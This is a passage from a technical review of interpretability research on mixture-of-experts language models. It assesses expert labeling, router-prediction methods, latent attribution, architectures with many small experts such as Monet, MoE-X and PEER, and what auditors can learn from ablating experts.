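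4. Gemini then judged which of 20 other sequences fitted the label. Ten came from the expert's own top 40 and ten from other experts in the same layer.

Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for accepting every sequence. Some labels are quite specific. One OLMoE expert completes terms from role-playing games, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

However, these sequences show only an expert's peak. Two million tokens make 62,500 sequences, so the top 40 are fewer than one in 1,500. The average OLMoE expert processes 250,000 of those tokens, since the router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token. Both the label and its test come from the top 40, so most of the tokens an expert processes could have nothing to do with its label without lowering its score.

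Some experts do several things even where they activate most strongly. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 sequences contained "i.e.", and Gemini labelled the expert as completing abbreviations. It also completed "Answers", "jungle" and web addresses, so the label fitted only three of its ten test sequences. One ERNIE label covers both the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions.

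A label can also score well but be wrong about what activates the expert. Gemini labeled another OLMoE expert as responding to names from non-Western cultures, and the label scored 0.88. After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa", which are common in those names.

### The trigger-and-target test

A label that describes when an expert is active may not describe its effect on the model's output. To test this, Herbst and colleagues picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini wrote 20 short texts for each expert, using only its label, and the researchers checked the texts by hand. Each text has a trigger word, where the router should select the expert, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target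 is "room".

They then ranked the layer's 64 experts by how much each one directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases the labeled expert came first or at least in the top eight. On texts written for other experts in the same layer, the router left the labeled expert out 80% of the time.

Ranking first is better evidence than ranking in the top eight that an expert does what its label describes. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the target at all ranks in the top eight. The top-eight result therefore mostly shows that the label predicts when the expert is selected, and an expert would be selected by chance one time in eight.

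The 80% figure isn't evidence of unusual selectivity either. If it refers to the trigger word alone, the router would pass over a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time. It is still a useful baseline, because the router selected the same experts much more often on the texts written for them.

The labels therefore seem to describe something real, but they may not cover everything the experts do, because Gemini wrote the test texts from the labels. The ranking also counts only direct effects on the output, and Herbst and colleagues did not switch any experts off to see what changed.

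### Narrow or scattered

Herbst and colleagues' second argument that experts have narrow tasks is based on the words each expert promotes. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar words, then compared the mix of clusters each expert promotes with the average mix for its layer. They scored the difference from 0, when the two mixes are the same, to 1, when they don't overlap.

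An expert on a broad domain should already stand out with 10 clusters, while an expert on a narrow task should stand out only with thousands. In OLMoE's late layers, scores were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. For the expert that closes LaTeX brackets, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

Some rise is expected for almost any expert, because splitting clusters into smaller ones never reduces this kind of score. (The clusterings here are separate, so the rule holds only approximately.) More importantly, an expert with many unrelated specialties would produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 10 broad clusters, each made up of 500 small ones, and the layer as a whole promotes all of them equally. Two experts that each promote ten small clusters would get these scores:

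| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small clusters from one broad cluster | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| One small cluster from each of the ten broad clusters | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The scattered expert scores low with 10 clusters and high with 5,000. The measurements show that late experts promote distinctive words, but not that each expert's words are related.

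### Superposed specialization

Lasy and colleagues observe that text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They describe two hypotheses about whether those topics are related. Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert's topics form one coherent domain, such as medicine. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, the topics are mostly unrelated, and the expert resembles a polysemantic neuron on a larger scale.

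They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated topics. One is that topics can share neurons without interfering if they rarely occur together. Income tax and property tax often come up in the same passage, so they would interfere with each other, while income tax and chess openings would not.

The other reason is load balancing. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep them all in use. Each expert then learns a bit of every subject.

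This second argument depends on how much text the balancing covers at once. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE trains on batches of 4 million tokens, which should contain many subjects. The argument is stronger for a model that balances experts within each sequence. This fits DeepSeek's finding that experts differed more between domains under looser, batch-wide balancing.

### Eleven topics out of twenty

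To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs to find the features that lead the router to select an expert. They estimated how much removing each feature would lower the expert's router score relative to the score the expert needs to be selected. They took the 20 features with the strongest effect specific to that expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 topic clusters.

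An expert devoted to one domain should have all 20 latents in one cluster. If the latents fell at random into 50 equally likely clusters, they would occupy 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, clusters on average. The measured average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

So the topics are more related than they would be by chance, but they fall into far more than one cluster. A single cluster is a strict standard, though, because with 50 clusters for all kinds of text, a broad domain such as programming could easily span several. The count also doesn't show how the latents are distributed. An expert with ten latents in one cluster and one in each of ten others would occupy 11 clusters, although half its latents concern the same topic.

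The result is therefore evidence against experts having only one narrow topic, but an expert could still have a main topic and some smaller ones. Lasy and colleagues go further in their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, where they claim that experts "don't specialise in one field at all". They are more careful in the paper, where they acknowledge that the experts keep some thematic coherence.

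They also checked whether each expert specializes in one source of text. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including code, scientific papers and legal texts, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received the sources in roughly the same proportions as in the whole sample. This is good evidence that experts don't each cover one source, though an expert could still cover a domain that spans several sources.

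### Predicting when the router selects an expert

Lasy and colleagues then built RouterInterp, a method that describes an expert by combining its topics. For each of up to 45 latents per expert, it shows a language model some passages where the latent is active and the router selects the expert, and others where the latent is active but the router doesn't select the expert. The model then writes one description of the expert, which may list several unrelated topics. For one gpt-oss-20b expert, the description lists bruises and other injuries, electronic components, the ends of brand names, and code.

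To score a description, another language model uses it to predict whether the router selected the expert in 100 new passages. The correct answer is yes for 15 of them. Lasy and colleagues ran the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues through the same test:

| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Checking for the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
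| Labels from the strongest examples (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The scores of 0.49 and 0.60 are lower than the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but much of the gap comes from the mix of positive and negative passages. Suppose a label correctly accepts 8 of 10 positive passages and wrongly accepts 2 of 10 negative ones, for an F1 of 0.8. At the same rates, it would accept 12 of 15 positives and 17 of 85 negatives in the new test, for an F1 of 0.55.

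The labels based on the strongest examples did worse than that. This test uses ordinary passages and a stricter judge. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. This is direct evidence that describing an expert by its strongest examples can miss most of its range.

RouterInterp's descriptions are incomplete too. On gpt-oss-20b, they caught about 64% of the passages in which the router selected the expert, and more than half of the passages they flagged were ones in which it did not. Adding latents kept improving the score until there were 45, though the gains were small after 25. If each expert had one simple trigger, a few latents should have been enough.

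RouterInterp also describes only which tokens reach an expert, not what the expert adds to them. Some of the expert's apparent breadth may therefore come from tokens to which it adds very little.

### Splitting a latent over its experts

Zhuo and colleagues measure what experts contribute instead of when the router selects them. They trained an SAE on the output of an MoE layer, **y**, which is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, **u**, multiplied by their router weights, g. Each SAE latent reads the output with a vector **w** and adds a constant b. Its activation, when it is active, is therefore:

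f = **w** · **y** + b = g₁(**w** · **u**₁) + g₂(**w** · **u**₂) + … + b

Each term belongs to one expert, so the equation divides the activation among the experts exactly. Suppose three selected experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their outputs have dot products of 4, 1 and −1 with **w**. They contribute 2.0, 0.3 and −0.2. If b is −0.1, adding it to these contributions gives an activation of 2.0.

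Zhuo and colleagues leave out negative contributions, because they can't observe cases where an expert suppressed a latent completely. In the example, the first expert's share is then 2.0 ÷ 2.3, or 87%, and the second's is 13%. They average these shares over 1.5 billion tokens of text and say an expert "dominates" a latent if its share is at least 20%.

They applied the method to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using an SAE with 1,048,576 latents for each:

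| Experts that dominate a latent | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| One | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Three or more | 3.1% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

A dominant expert can supply as little as 25% of a latent's activation if many others supply less than 20% each. But contributions are concentrated. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a latent on a given token supplies 51% of the activation on average. This doesn't simply reflect the router's weights, since the largest weight averages only 23%.

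The split is exact only for the SAE's latents. The SAE doesn't explain 12.6% of the variance in layer 4's output, 25.1% in layer 30's and 7.6% in layer 46's.

### Java experts and odd pairings

The sets of latents that different experts dominate hardly overlap, and between 37% and 41% of expert pairs share no latents. Assigning latents to experts at random would also produce sets that don't overlap, so this doesn't show that each set has a theme.

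The descriptions of the latents are better evidence. Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's set in layer 30, described them with GPT-5.5, and asked it whether each description fitted the expert's apparent theme. They report the results for four experts:

| Theme | Share of the expert's latents | Share of latents sampled from other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
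| Web front-end development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Each of these experts clearly has a main subject, narrower than "code" or "mathematics". But Zhuo and colleagues chose them as examples, so they may be more coherent than most experts.

The labels for all 128 experts in the layer are more mixed. At least a dozen join themes with no obvious connection, such as algorithms and muscular fitness, Christian theology and role-playing games, or string manipulation and recipes. The labels probably understate the variety, because GPT-5.5 wrote each one from only the most frequent words in an expert's descriptions, with a nine-word limit and instructions to drop the less prominent themes if they didn't fit.

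The shares in the table also count every latent equally, however often it is active. The Java expert's other latents might include some for punctuation that are active in nearly every document. Java latents could then make up 87% of the expert's total but account for much less of what it computes. Feature splitting could also raise the share, because a large SAE may represent one aspect of Java with dozens of similar latents.

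### One expert per feature, thousands of features per expert

Most latents have one or two dominant experts, but an expert is dominant for thousands of latents on average. Dividing 1,048,576 latents evenly among 128 experts would give about 8,200 each. The actual averages are between 9,200 and 11,400, because a latent shared by several experts is counted for each of them. Even the expert with the fewest has 83.

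All three results could be true of the same expert. Suppose an expert dominates 8,000 latents, 6,000 of them about Java and the rest about various other subjects. If its largest outputs occur on Java code, Herbst and colleagues would label it a Java expert, and the label would score well. Zhuo and colleagues would find that 75% of its latents fit the theme.

If the 20 latents that best predict the expert's selection had the same proportions, 15 would concern Java and five would not. The Java latents might fall into five topic clusters, such as imports, databases, mobile apps, error messages and documentation, and the other five latents might each form their own cluster. That makes ten clusters, close to the 10.8 and 11.3 that Lasy and colleagues measured.

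The example shows that the findings are compatible, though real experts may look different. The studies make it likely that experts divide up a layer's features and that many experts have a recognizable main subject or task. They give little support to the stronger claim that a short label covers everything an expert does, and the clearest evidence against that claim is Lasy and colleagues' test of labels from the strongest examples.

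The old dispute between domains and tokens also seems to have no single answer, since some experts fit the domain view and others are closer to the token view. Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the 128 experts of layer 30 into groups based on their labels. It put 28 in computing and 20 in mathematics and reasoning, but 36 in groups based on text form, language, or names and identifiers.

The answer also depends on the model. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from the token alone with an F1 of 0.56 in a middle layer of OLMoE, but only 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b. With SAE latents, which take context into account, the scores were 0.74 and 0.73 respectively.

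Counting the tokens an expert receives can also hide its subject. The tokens the router sends most heavily to the expert on algorithms and fitness are words like "the" and "of". One of that expert's latents is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, but a token count would record that sign only as a symbol.

Nobody has published results from all three methods on the same experts. Layer 15 of OLMoE would be a convenient place to start, because Herbst and colleagues have labeled its experts and Lasy and colleagues have trained an SAE for it. It contains the expert that closes LaTeX brackets, whose label scored a perfect 1.0. If the latents that predict this expert's selection mostly concern mathematical notation, the label describes the expert well. If they cover ten unrelated topics, the label describes only the expert's strongest behavior.

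## What happens to interpretability as experts shrink

If experts cover several topics because a layer has too few of them, the obvious remedy is to have more and smaller experts, until each topic can have its own. That involves two changes, to the number of experts and to the width of each, and few experiments separate them. (The cleaner neurons that Herbst and colleagues report in sparser models go with the share of experts a token uses, which is a third quantity.)

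### More experts for the same image classes

The clearest trend comes from image classification. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, fine-tuned two vision models, CLIP and DINO, on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes. They gave the models a layer with between 32 and 1,024 experts, then deleted one expert at a time. For each class, they computed the share of accuracy that the deletion cost:

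d = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

This gives each expert a list of 1,000 values. A perfectly monosemantic expert would have a 1 for one class and a 0 for every other. An expert's polysemanticity is the distance between its actual list and the ideal list for the class it affects most, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

| Effect of deleting the expert | Polysemanticity |
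|---|---|
| One class falls to zero accuracy | 0 |
| One class falls to zero and another loses half its accuracy | 0.5 |
| One class loses a tenth of its accuracy | 0.9 |
| Two classes fall to zero | 1 |
| 31 classes fall to zero | 5.5 |

The average fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, in both models, whether the layer was last or next to last. In a layer with 32 experts, one expert processed alligators, limousines and a quilt.

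The score depends on both how many classes an expert affects and how easily other experts can replace it. As the third row shows, an expert that affects only one class still scores 0.9 if other experts can largely replace it. Replaceability probably doesn't explain the trend, because adding experts should make each one easier to replace and so raise the score. A simpler explanation is that 32 experts have to handle about 31 classes each, while 1,024 experts are enough for one per class. Text doesn't come with a list of 1,000 classes, so it's hard to say how many experts would be enough for a language model.

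These experts also don't get narrower as their number grows, so the result concerns the number of experts and not their size. Each expert's weight matrix is a different mix of the same shared components, and a new expert adds only its mixing weights and a router vector. Oldfield and colleagues also trained a language model of 124 million parameters with 256 experts per block. Its loss was 2.886 or 2.893, depending on how the layer shares its components, slightly higher than the dense version's 2.876. They found experts for compound adjectives and for equality signs, but show only examples and acknowledge that not every expert was monosemantic.

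### Monet's 262,144 experts

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces Monet, a language model with many more experts, 262,144 in every layer. PEER, which has a million single-neuron experts, stores each one separately, which would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer at a token-vector width of 2,048. Monet avoids this by assembling its experts from parts.

In the horizontal version, the layer stores a list of 512 reading halves, each a small block of neurons with their keys, and a list of 512 writing halves, each a set of value vectors. Any reading half can pair with any writing half, giving 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Doubling the length of both lists doubles the parameters but quadruples the number of experts. In the vertical version, each expert instead takes half of its neurons from one list and half from the other.

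The router scores the two lists separately and multiplies the scores. If it gives two reading halves weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and two writing halves 0.7 and 0.3, the layer uses all four combinations, with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. A single routing head can't use the first and last combinations without also using the other two.

Monet's experts are therefore less separate than you would expect from their number. In the horizontal version, 512 experts share each reading half, so their neurons have identical activations on every token. The experts differ only in what they write and how much weight the router gives them. If one of those neurons is polysemantic, it is polysemantic in all 512 experts.

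Monet doesn't save the computation that MoE models usually save, either. It computes all the halves for every token and then gives most of them a weight of zero, because skipping them individually would be inefficient on the hardware. Park, Ahn and colleagues compared it with dense models in the style of Llama, training all of them on 100 billion tokens. These are average scores on eight benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt:

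| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |

The vertical version loses about one point and the horizontal version about two, although both have slightly more parameters than the dense models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest models lose 1.7 and 3.2 points. These losses are small compared with Gemma 2 2B's drop from 57.1 to 47.3 when SAE reconstructions replaced the outputs of its feed-forward layers.

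### Removing a domain

The main evidence that Monet's experts specialize comes from deleting them. Park, Ahn and colleagues sorted questions into 14 domains and assigned an expert to a domain if the router was at least twice as likely to use it there as in any other. They then deleted one domain's experts at a time, about 2.2% of the total on average, and retested the model on MMLU.

They did something similar to three other models. OLMoE had no experts that met the twofold rule, so they removed the ones that were most often the top choice in a domain. In a dense Llama-style model they suppressed neurons, and in Gemma 2 they suppressed SAE latents. Averaging their results over the 14 domains gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

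| Model | Target domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion parameters | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B with SAEs | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet's deletions are clearly the most selective. Biology scores fell by 4.7 points and chemistry scores by 5.5, but law scores fell by only 0.8. For Gemma 2, nearly all the damage came from inserting the SAEs rather than from suppressing the chosen latents.

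The deletions leave most of the model's ability in a domain intact. A Monet model of 1.4 billion parameters scores about 34% to 35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so losing 2.7 points removes a bit more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Some domains also have few questions. Engineering scores change in steps of 0.7 points, which implies about 145 questions, so the 4.1-point drop there amounts to six questions.

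The comparison also doesn't control for the amount removed. The dense model lost an average of 6% of its neurons per domain, nearly three times the share removed from Monet, which could explain some of the damage in other domains.

The results were stronger for programming languages. Park, Ahn and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems for which at least one of 100 generated programs worked. Deleting the Python experts cut this share by 30.6 points in Python and by an average of 1.1 points in five other languages. Deleting the JavaScript experts caused the smallest drop in the target language, 9.1 points, with an average drop of 1.4 points in the others. The largest side effect came from deleting the Java experts, which cut the Python score by 5.3 points.

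They also deleted experts whose router scores rose with the toxicity of the text. Removing 4.1% of the experts cut the probability of toxic output after toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, with no change in the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4% cut the probability to 56% and lowered the average benchmark score by 1.1 points.

All these tests delete experts in bulk. In a layer of 262,144 experts, 2.2% is about 5,800, and deleting that many at once shows that the group belongs mostly to one domain. But each expert in the group could still respond to several unrelated things within biology, or even to a few outside it.

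Park, Ahn and colleagues cite one expert that responds to "Bay" in place names and another that responds to it in "Bayesian" as evidence that single experts track meaning and not just spelling. But seven of the ten strongest examples for the place-name expert are the word "Water", mostly in the names of organizations such as the San Diego County Water Authority. This expert might respond to regional institutions, or to two different things. Park, Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated descriptions of single experts quantitatively.

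### Sparse neurons inside routed experts

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) keeps a few wide experts and makes their neurons fire less often, instead of adding more experts. Its model, MoE-X, presented at ICML 2025, combines routing with neuron-level sparsity. Yang and colleagues treat the MoE layer as one very wide layer, as the shared formula allows. Eight experts of 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons, and a router that picks two experts sets at least 12,288 of those neurons to zero.

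All the neurons in the selected experts would normally be active. To activate fewer, Yang and colleagues used ReLU inside the experts, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. They also replaced the learned router with an estimate of how many neurons each expert would activate.

The estimate treats an expert's weights as random draws from Gaussian distributions, whose means and variances come from the actual weights. For a given token, the inputs to the expert's neurons then also follow a Gaussian, and ReLU keeps the positive ones:

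share of active neurons ≈ Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation)

Φ gives the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a value. If the inputs to one expert have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of its 2,048 neurons should fire, or 325. If a second expert of the same size has a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, about 31% should fire, or 632. The router gives the first expert a higher score. These scores depend directly on the experts' own weights, so training also pushes the experts towards firing more sparsely.

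This rule does not require an expert to be relevant to the token. In principle, an expert could receive a token because it has little relevant information about it. In practice, training still adjusts the scores along with the rest of the model, and the model performs well.

### Chess as an answer key

Chess makes it possible to check neurons against known facts, since the moves of a game determine the position on the board. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models to predict the next character in written records of games. They then measured two things. Coverage takes each property of the board, finds the neuron that detects it best, and averages those neurons' F1 scores. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the board. All the models below had the same number of active parameters:

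| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| MoE, 2 of 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 2 of 8 experts | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |

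The models with two wide experts active did best, and the models with the smallest or most numerous experts did worse than an ordinary dense model. If shrinking experts made them cleaner, we would expect the opposite.

In ablations, most of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction over an ordinary MoE came from ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only another 0.011. Coverage barely changed. But switching the dense model to ReLU lowered both scores, so sparse firing seems to help only in combination with something else, possibly the MoE's greater total width.

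Width mattered in an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues. A dense layer of 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. A layer a quarter as wide plus an SAE with 4,096 latents, similar in total size, reached 0.45. The wider layer also beat MoE-X, which scored 0.428, though it runs twice as many neurons per token as MoE-X does.

The training method also complicates the comparison, because MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model. When Yang and colleagues trained it from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, close to the dense model's 0.608 and below the 0.674 that the dense model reached with extra training. Its coverage was 0.398, still above both dense scores. Much of the headline result therefore depends on converting a trained dense model into experts, not on the MoE-X design alone.

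### MoE-X on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues trained a small and a medium MoE-X, built from eight experts on the pattern of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. They use 180 million and 555 million parameters per token. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, these were the perplexities:

| Model | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Dense GPT-2 | 22.83 | 17.19 |
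| Ordinary MoE | 18.36 | 15.43 |
| MoE-X | 19.42 | 14.78 |

MoE-X beats the dense models, but it uses about 50% more active parameters. It performs about as well as the ordinary MoE, which is a fairer comparison. Running the small GPT-2 through an SAE raised its perplexity to 31.60.

Yang and colleagues tested interpretability with a method like AutoInterp, using 1,000 random neurons or latents from each model and 200 passages per neuron or latent. Half of the passages activated it, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, which is a better test than using only the strongest. The small MoE-X matched the SAE on the small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X did better than that same SAE, but some of the difference may come from the medium model's larger size.

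### What is known about single-neuron experts

PEER's row in the chess table appears to be the only published interpretability score for its experts. The score covers the whole expert because Yang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its router weight before testing it.

Low coverage alone wouldn't prove that PEER's neurons are polysemantic. Suppose ten neurons detect a knight on the same square, each in a different tenth of the positions where it occurs and without false alarms. Each neuron is monosemantic, but its recall is 10% and its F1 is only 0.18. A large pool of tiny experts might well split properties this way. But reconstruction uses the neurons together, so splitting should affect it less, yet PEER falls furthest behind the dense model on reconstruction.

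Yang and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the product keys, which both PEER and Monet use and which tie the experts' router scores together. If so, the cause is the search method, not the size of the experts, and a router with a separate key for each neuron might do better. They didn't test this, and they didn't vary the size of PEER's experts or the number in its pool.

The other work on the question is informal. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to build language models from rank-one experts. Each has one reading vector and one writing vector, like a PEER expert. A router first picks a pool of experts, and pools have come to specialize in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. According to the post, the experts themselves haven't been shown to be monosemantic. All the models have under a billion parameters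 and were trained for less than a day on one or two GPUs.

A commenter on a related post, *Research Log*, recalls training MoE models with smaller and smaller experts. At first the experts seemed to specialize only in patterns that could also be found by clustering the token vectors. Later analysis found that they picked out more abstract functions, while properties such as language stayed in the token vectors. The comment gives no figures, but it suggests a useful control for any study of what tiny experts select, which is to check whether clustering the token vectors gives the same groups.

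### A neuron with a key

When an expert has only one neuron, whether the expert does one thing depends mostly on whether that neuron is monosemantic. An expert this small can't combine hundreds of monosemantic neurons with different functions, but shrinking the expert doesn't make the neuron itself any more monosemantic.

Ordinary neurons are not especially interpretable. In a layer of Gemma 3 270M, *DUNE* (2026) gives neurons an automated interpretability score of 63.4, compared with 73.3 to 80.2 for the latents of three SAEs. Having more neurons might help, since Jermyn and colleagues found that toy models became more monosemantic with more neurons per layer. The structure of the data matters too. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), many neurons in plain dense layers specialized in a single cluster when the toy data came in clusters, even without a router.

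A single-neuron expert also has a router key, which can give the expert a clearer meaning than the neuron alone by excluding tokens that would trigger the neuron's second meaning. But the key may also match several things. If the neuron responds to closing brackets and days of the week, and the key matches both code and diaries, the expert will write the same vector for brackets in code and weekdays in diaries.

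In PEER, the same key can match unrelated things. The eight heads share keys but have separate query networks, so one head could select an expert for code and another could select it for diaries. A single key can correspond to eight different directions in the token's vector. A key's score is also the sum of two halves, so a strong match on one half can make up for a poor match on the other. For example, half-scores of 9 and 1 give the same total as 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. RouterInterp could describe what a key matches, but it couldn't describe when the expert's neuron fires.

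Combinations of experts can also have their own meanings. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction* gives the example of two experts that mean "dog" when only the first fires, "cat" when only the second fires, and "bird" when both fire. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples might label them "dog" and "cat" and miss the birds. The post's author, whose models use up to 12 experts per layer for each token, proposes checking whether pairs of experts fire together more often than independent experts would. That could flag pairs worth examining, but it can't show that a pair has a joint meaning, because experts for doctors and hospitals would also fire together while each kept a single meaning. A better check would be whether the pair's joint effect on the output differs from what their separate effects predict.

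## What an auditor can do with neurons, experts and tiny experts

An auditor wants to explain an output, such as a wrong medical answer, by pointing to parts of the model. That involves four questions:

1. Which units acted?
2. What does each of them do?
3. How much of the behavior do the listed units account for?
4. Does removing a unit change the output as its description predicts?

An exact record of which experts ran is little help to an auditor who doesn't know what those experts do. Even an accurate description of a unit is of little use if the unit has no effect on the output.

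### Which units acted

The first question is easy to answer for experts, because the router's choices form an exact list that takes almost no work to save. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 experts to describe. Each token uses eight experts per layer, which makes 48 × 8 = 384 expert calls per token and 192,000 for a 500-token answer.

The list of neurons is much longer. Each expert has 768 neurons, so 384 × 768 = 294,912 neurons run for every token. Few of their activations are exactly zero, so the auditor has to choose a cut-off. If 90% are negligible, about 29,500 remain. That assumption is optimistic, because 90% is near the top of the range that Park and colleagues found in eight other MoE models. A neuron that hardly affects a benchmark average may still matter for the output the auditor is examining.

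A PEER layer has 1,048,576 single-neuron experts and runs at most 128 of them per token. Its router gives an exact list too, and the list is short, but the catalog of units to describe is enormous. If all 48 layers were PEER layers, the counts would compare like this:

| Units | To describe | Active for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 384 |
| Neurons in those experts | 4.7 million | 294,912 |
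| The same neurons, ignoring the weakest 90% | 4.7 million | about 29,500 |
| Single-neuron experts in 48 PEER layers | 50.3 million | up to 6,144 |

At one minute per unit, about the pace of Anthropic's raters in the SoLU study, a person working without breaks would need 102 hours for the experts, nine years for the neurons and 96 years for the tiny experts. Language models write descriptions much faster, but the ratios between the three times stay the same.

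### What each unit does

Dividing a network into fewer units makes the description of each unit coarser. A description of a Qwen3 expert has to cover 768 neurons, and a short label based on the expert's strongest activity leaves out much of what else it does. There is less to describe in a single neuron, though it may still respond to several unrelated things. A tiny expert needs two descriptions, one for the key that selects it and one for its neuron.

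In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well expert boundaries match the neurons that a model uses for a subject. They calculated the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output as the product of its activation, its expert's router weight and the length of its value vector. They combined these contributions over nine kinds of text, such as code or medical multiple-choice questions, then picked the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six MoE models.

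Two samples of the same kind of text gave lists that shared 58% to 74% of their neurons. Lists for different kinds of text shared 15% to 24%, and random lists would share about 6%. So the lists reflect the kind of text, but a new sample of the same kind still changes at least a quarter of the entries.

The neurons on a list are concentrated in certain experts but not confined to them. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were on the list for only one kind of text. The experts with a disproportionate number of them made up 13% to 23% of a layer and contained 66% to 83% of these neurons. An auditor who described only those experts would miss the other 17% to 34%, and most of the neurons in those experts would not be on the list.

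Lists of neurons depend on the format of the task. On the same subject, lists from multiple-choice questions and from free-form answers shared only 35% of their neurons, while lists from two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A list compiled from exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons the model uses in conversation.

### How much the listed units account for

A layer's output is the sum of its units' contributions, so an auditor can always account for all of it by listing every unit. It is harder to shorten that list without losing the behavior being studied. Transluce's researchers managed this for verb agreement in a dense model.

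In MoE models, even a complete list of a layer's active experts may explain very little. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed the experts with the highest router weights for single tokens in OLMoE, one layer at a time. In the five layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 8%. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% fall in probability.

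An auditor could therefore describe all eight experts in an early layer perfectly and still explain almost nothing about the prediction. One possible reason is that early experts change the token's vector little. Removing one expert in the last layer moved the vector about 41 times as far as removing one in the first. The rest of the model may also compensate for the missing expert. However, the averages could hide a few tokens for which a single expert is decisive. The experiment also removed experts at only one token, so the model could still use intact information from earlier tokens.

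For single-neuron experts, the short active list should make this kind of test easy to run, but the PEER paper doesn't report one.

### Whether removal has the predicted effect

In three MoE models, Engmann and colleagues found that none of four usage statistics reliably predicted which of a token's active experts would do more harm if removed: how often the router picks the expert, its average router weight, and the size and variability of its activations. For each statistic, they ranked the token's active experts, removed the top-ranked and the bottom-ranked expert in turn, and compared the increases in loss. The expert's router weight for that particular token predicted the more harmful removal only in OLMoE's last layer, and weakly. With 200 tokens per test, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the result is enough to rule out usage counts as a substitute for removing experts.

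Removing one expert often has no specific effect either. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tests this directly for concepts such as religion and clock times, using 64 prompts per concept. It compares removing an expert associated with the concept with removing a matched expert that isn't. Removing the associated expert did not reliably damage the concept more. For clock times, one of the two measures had little chance of showing a difference because the model started with a probability of 99.98%. The paper suggests that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

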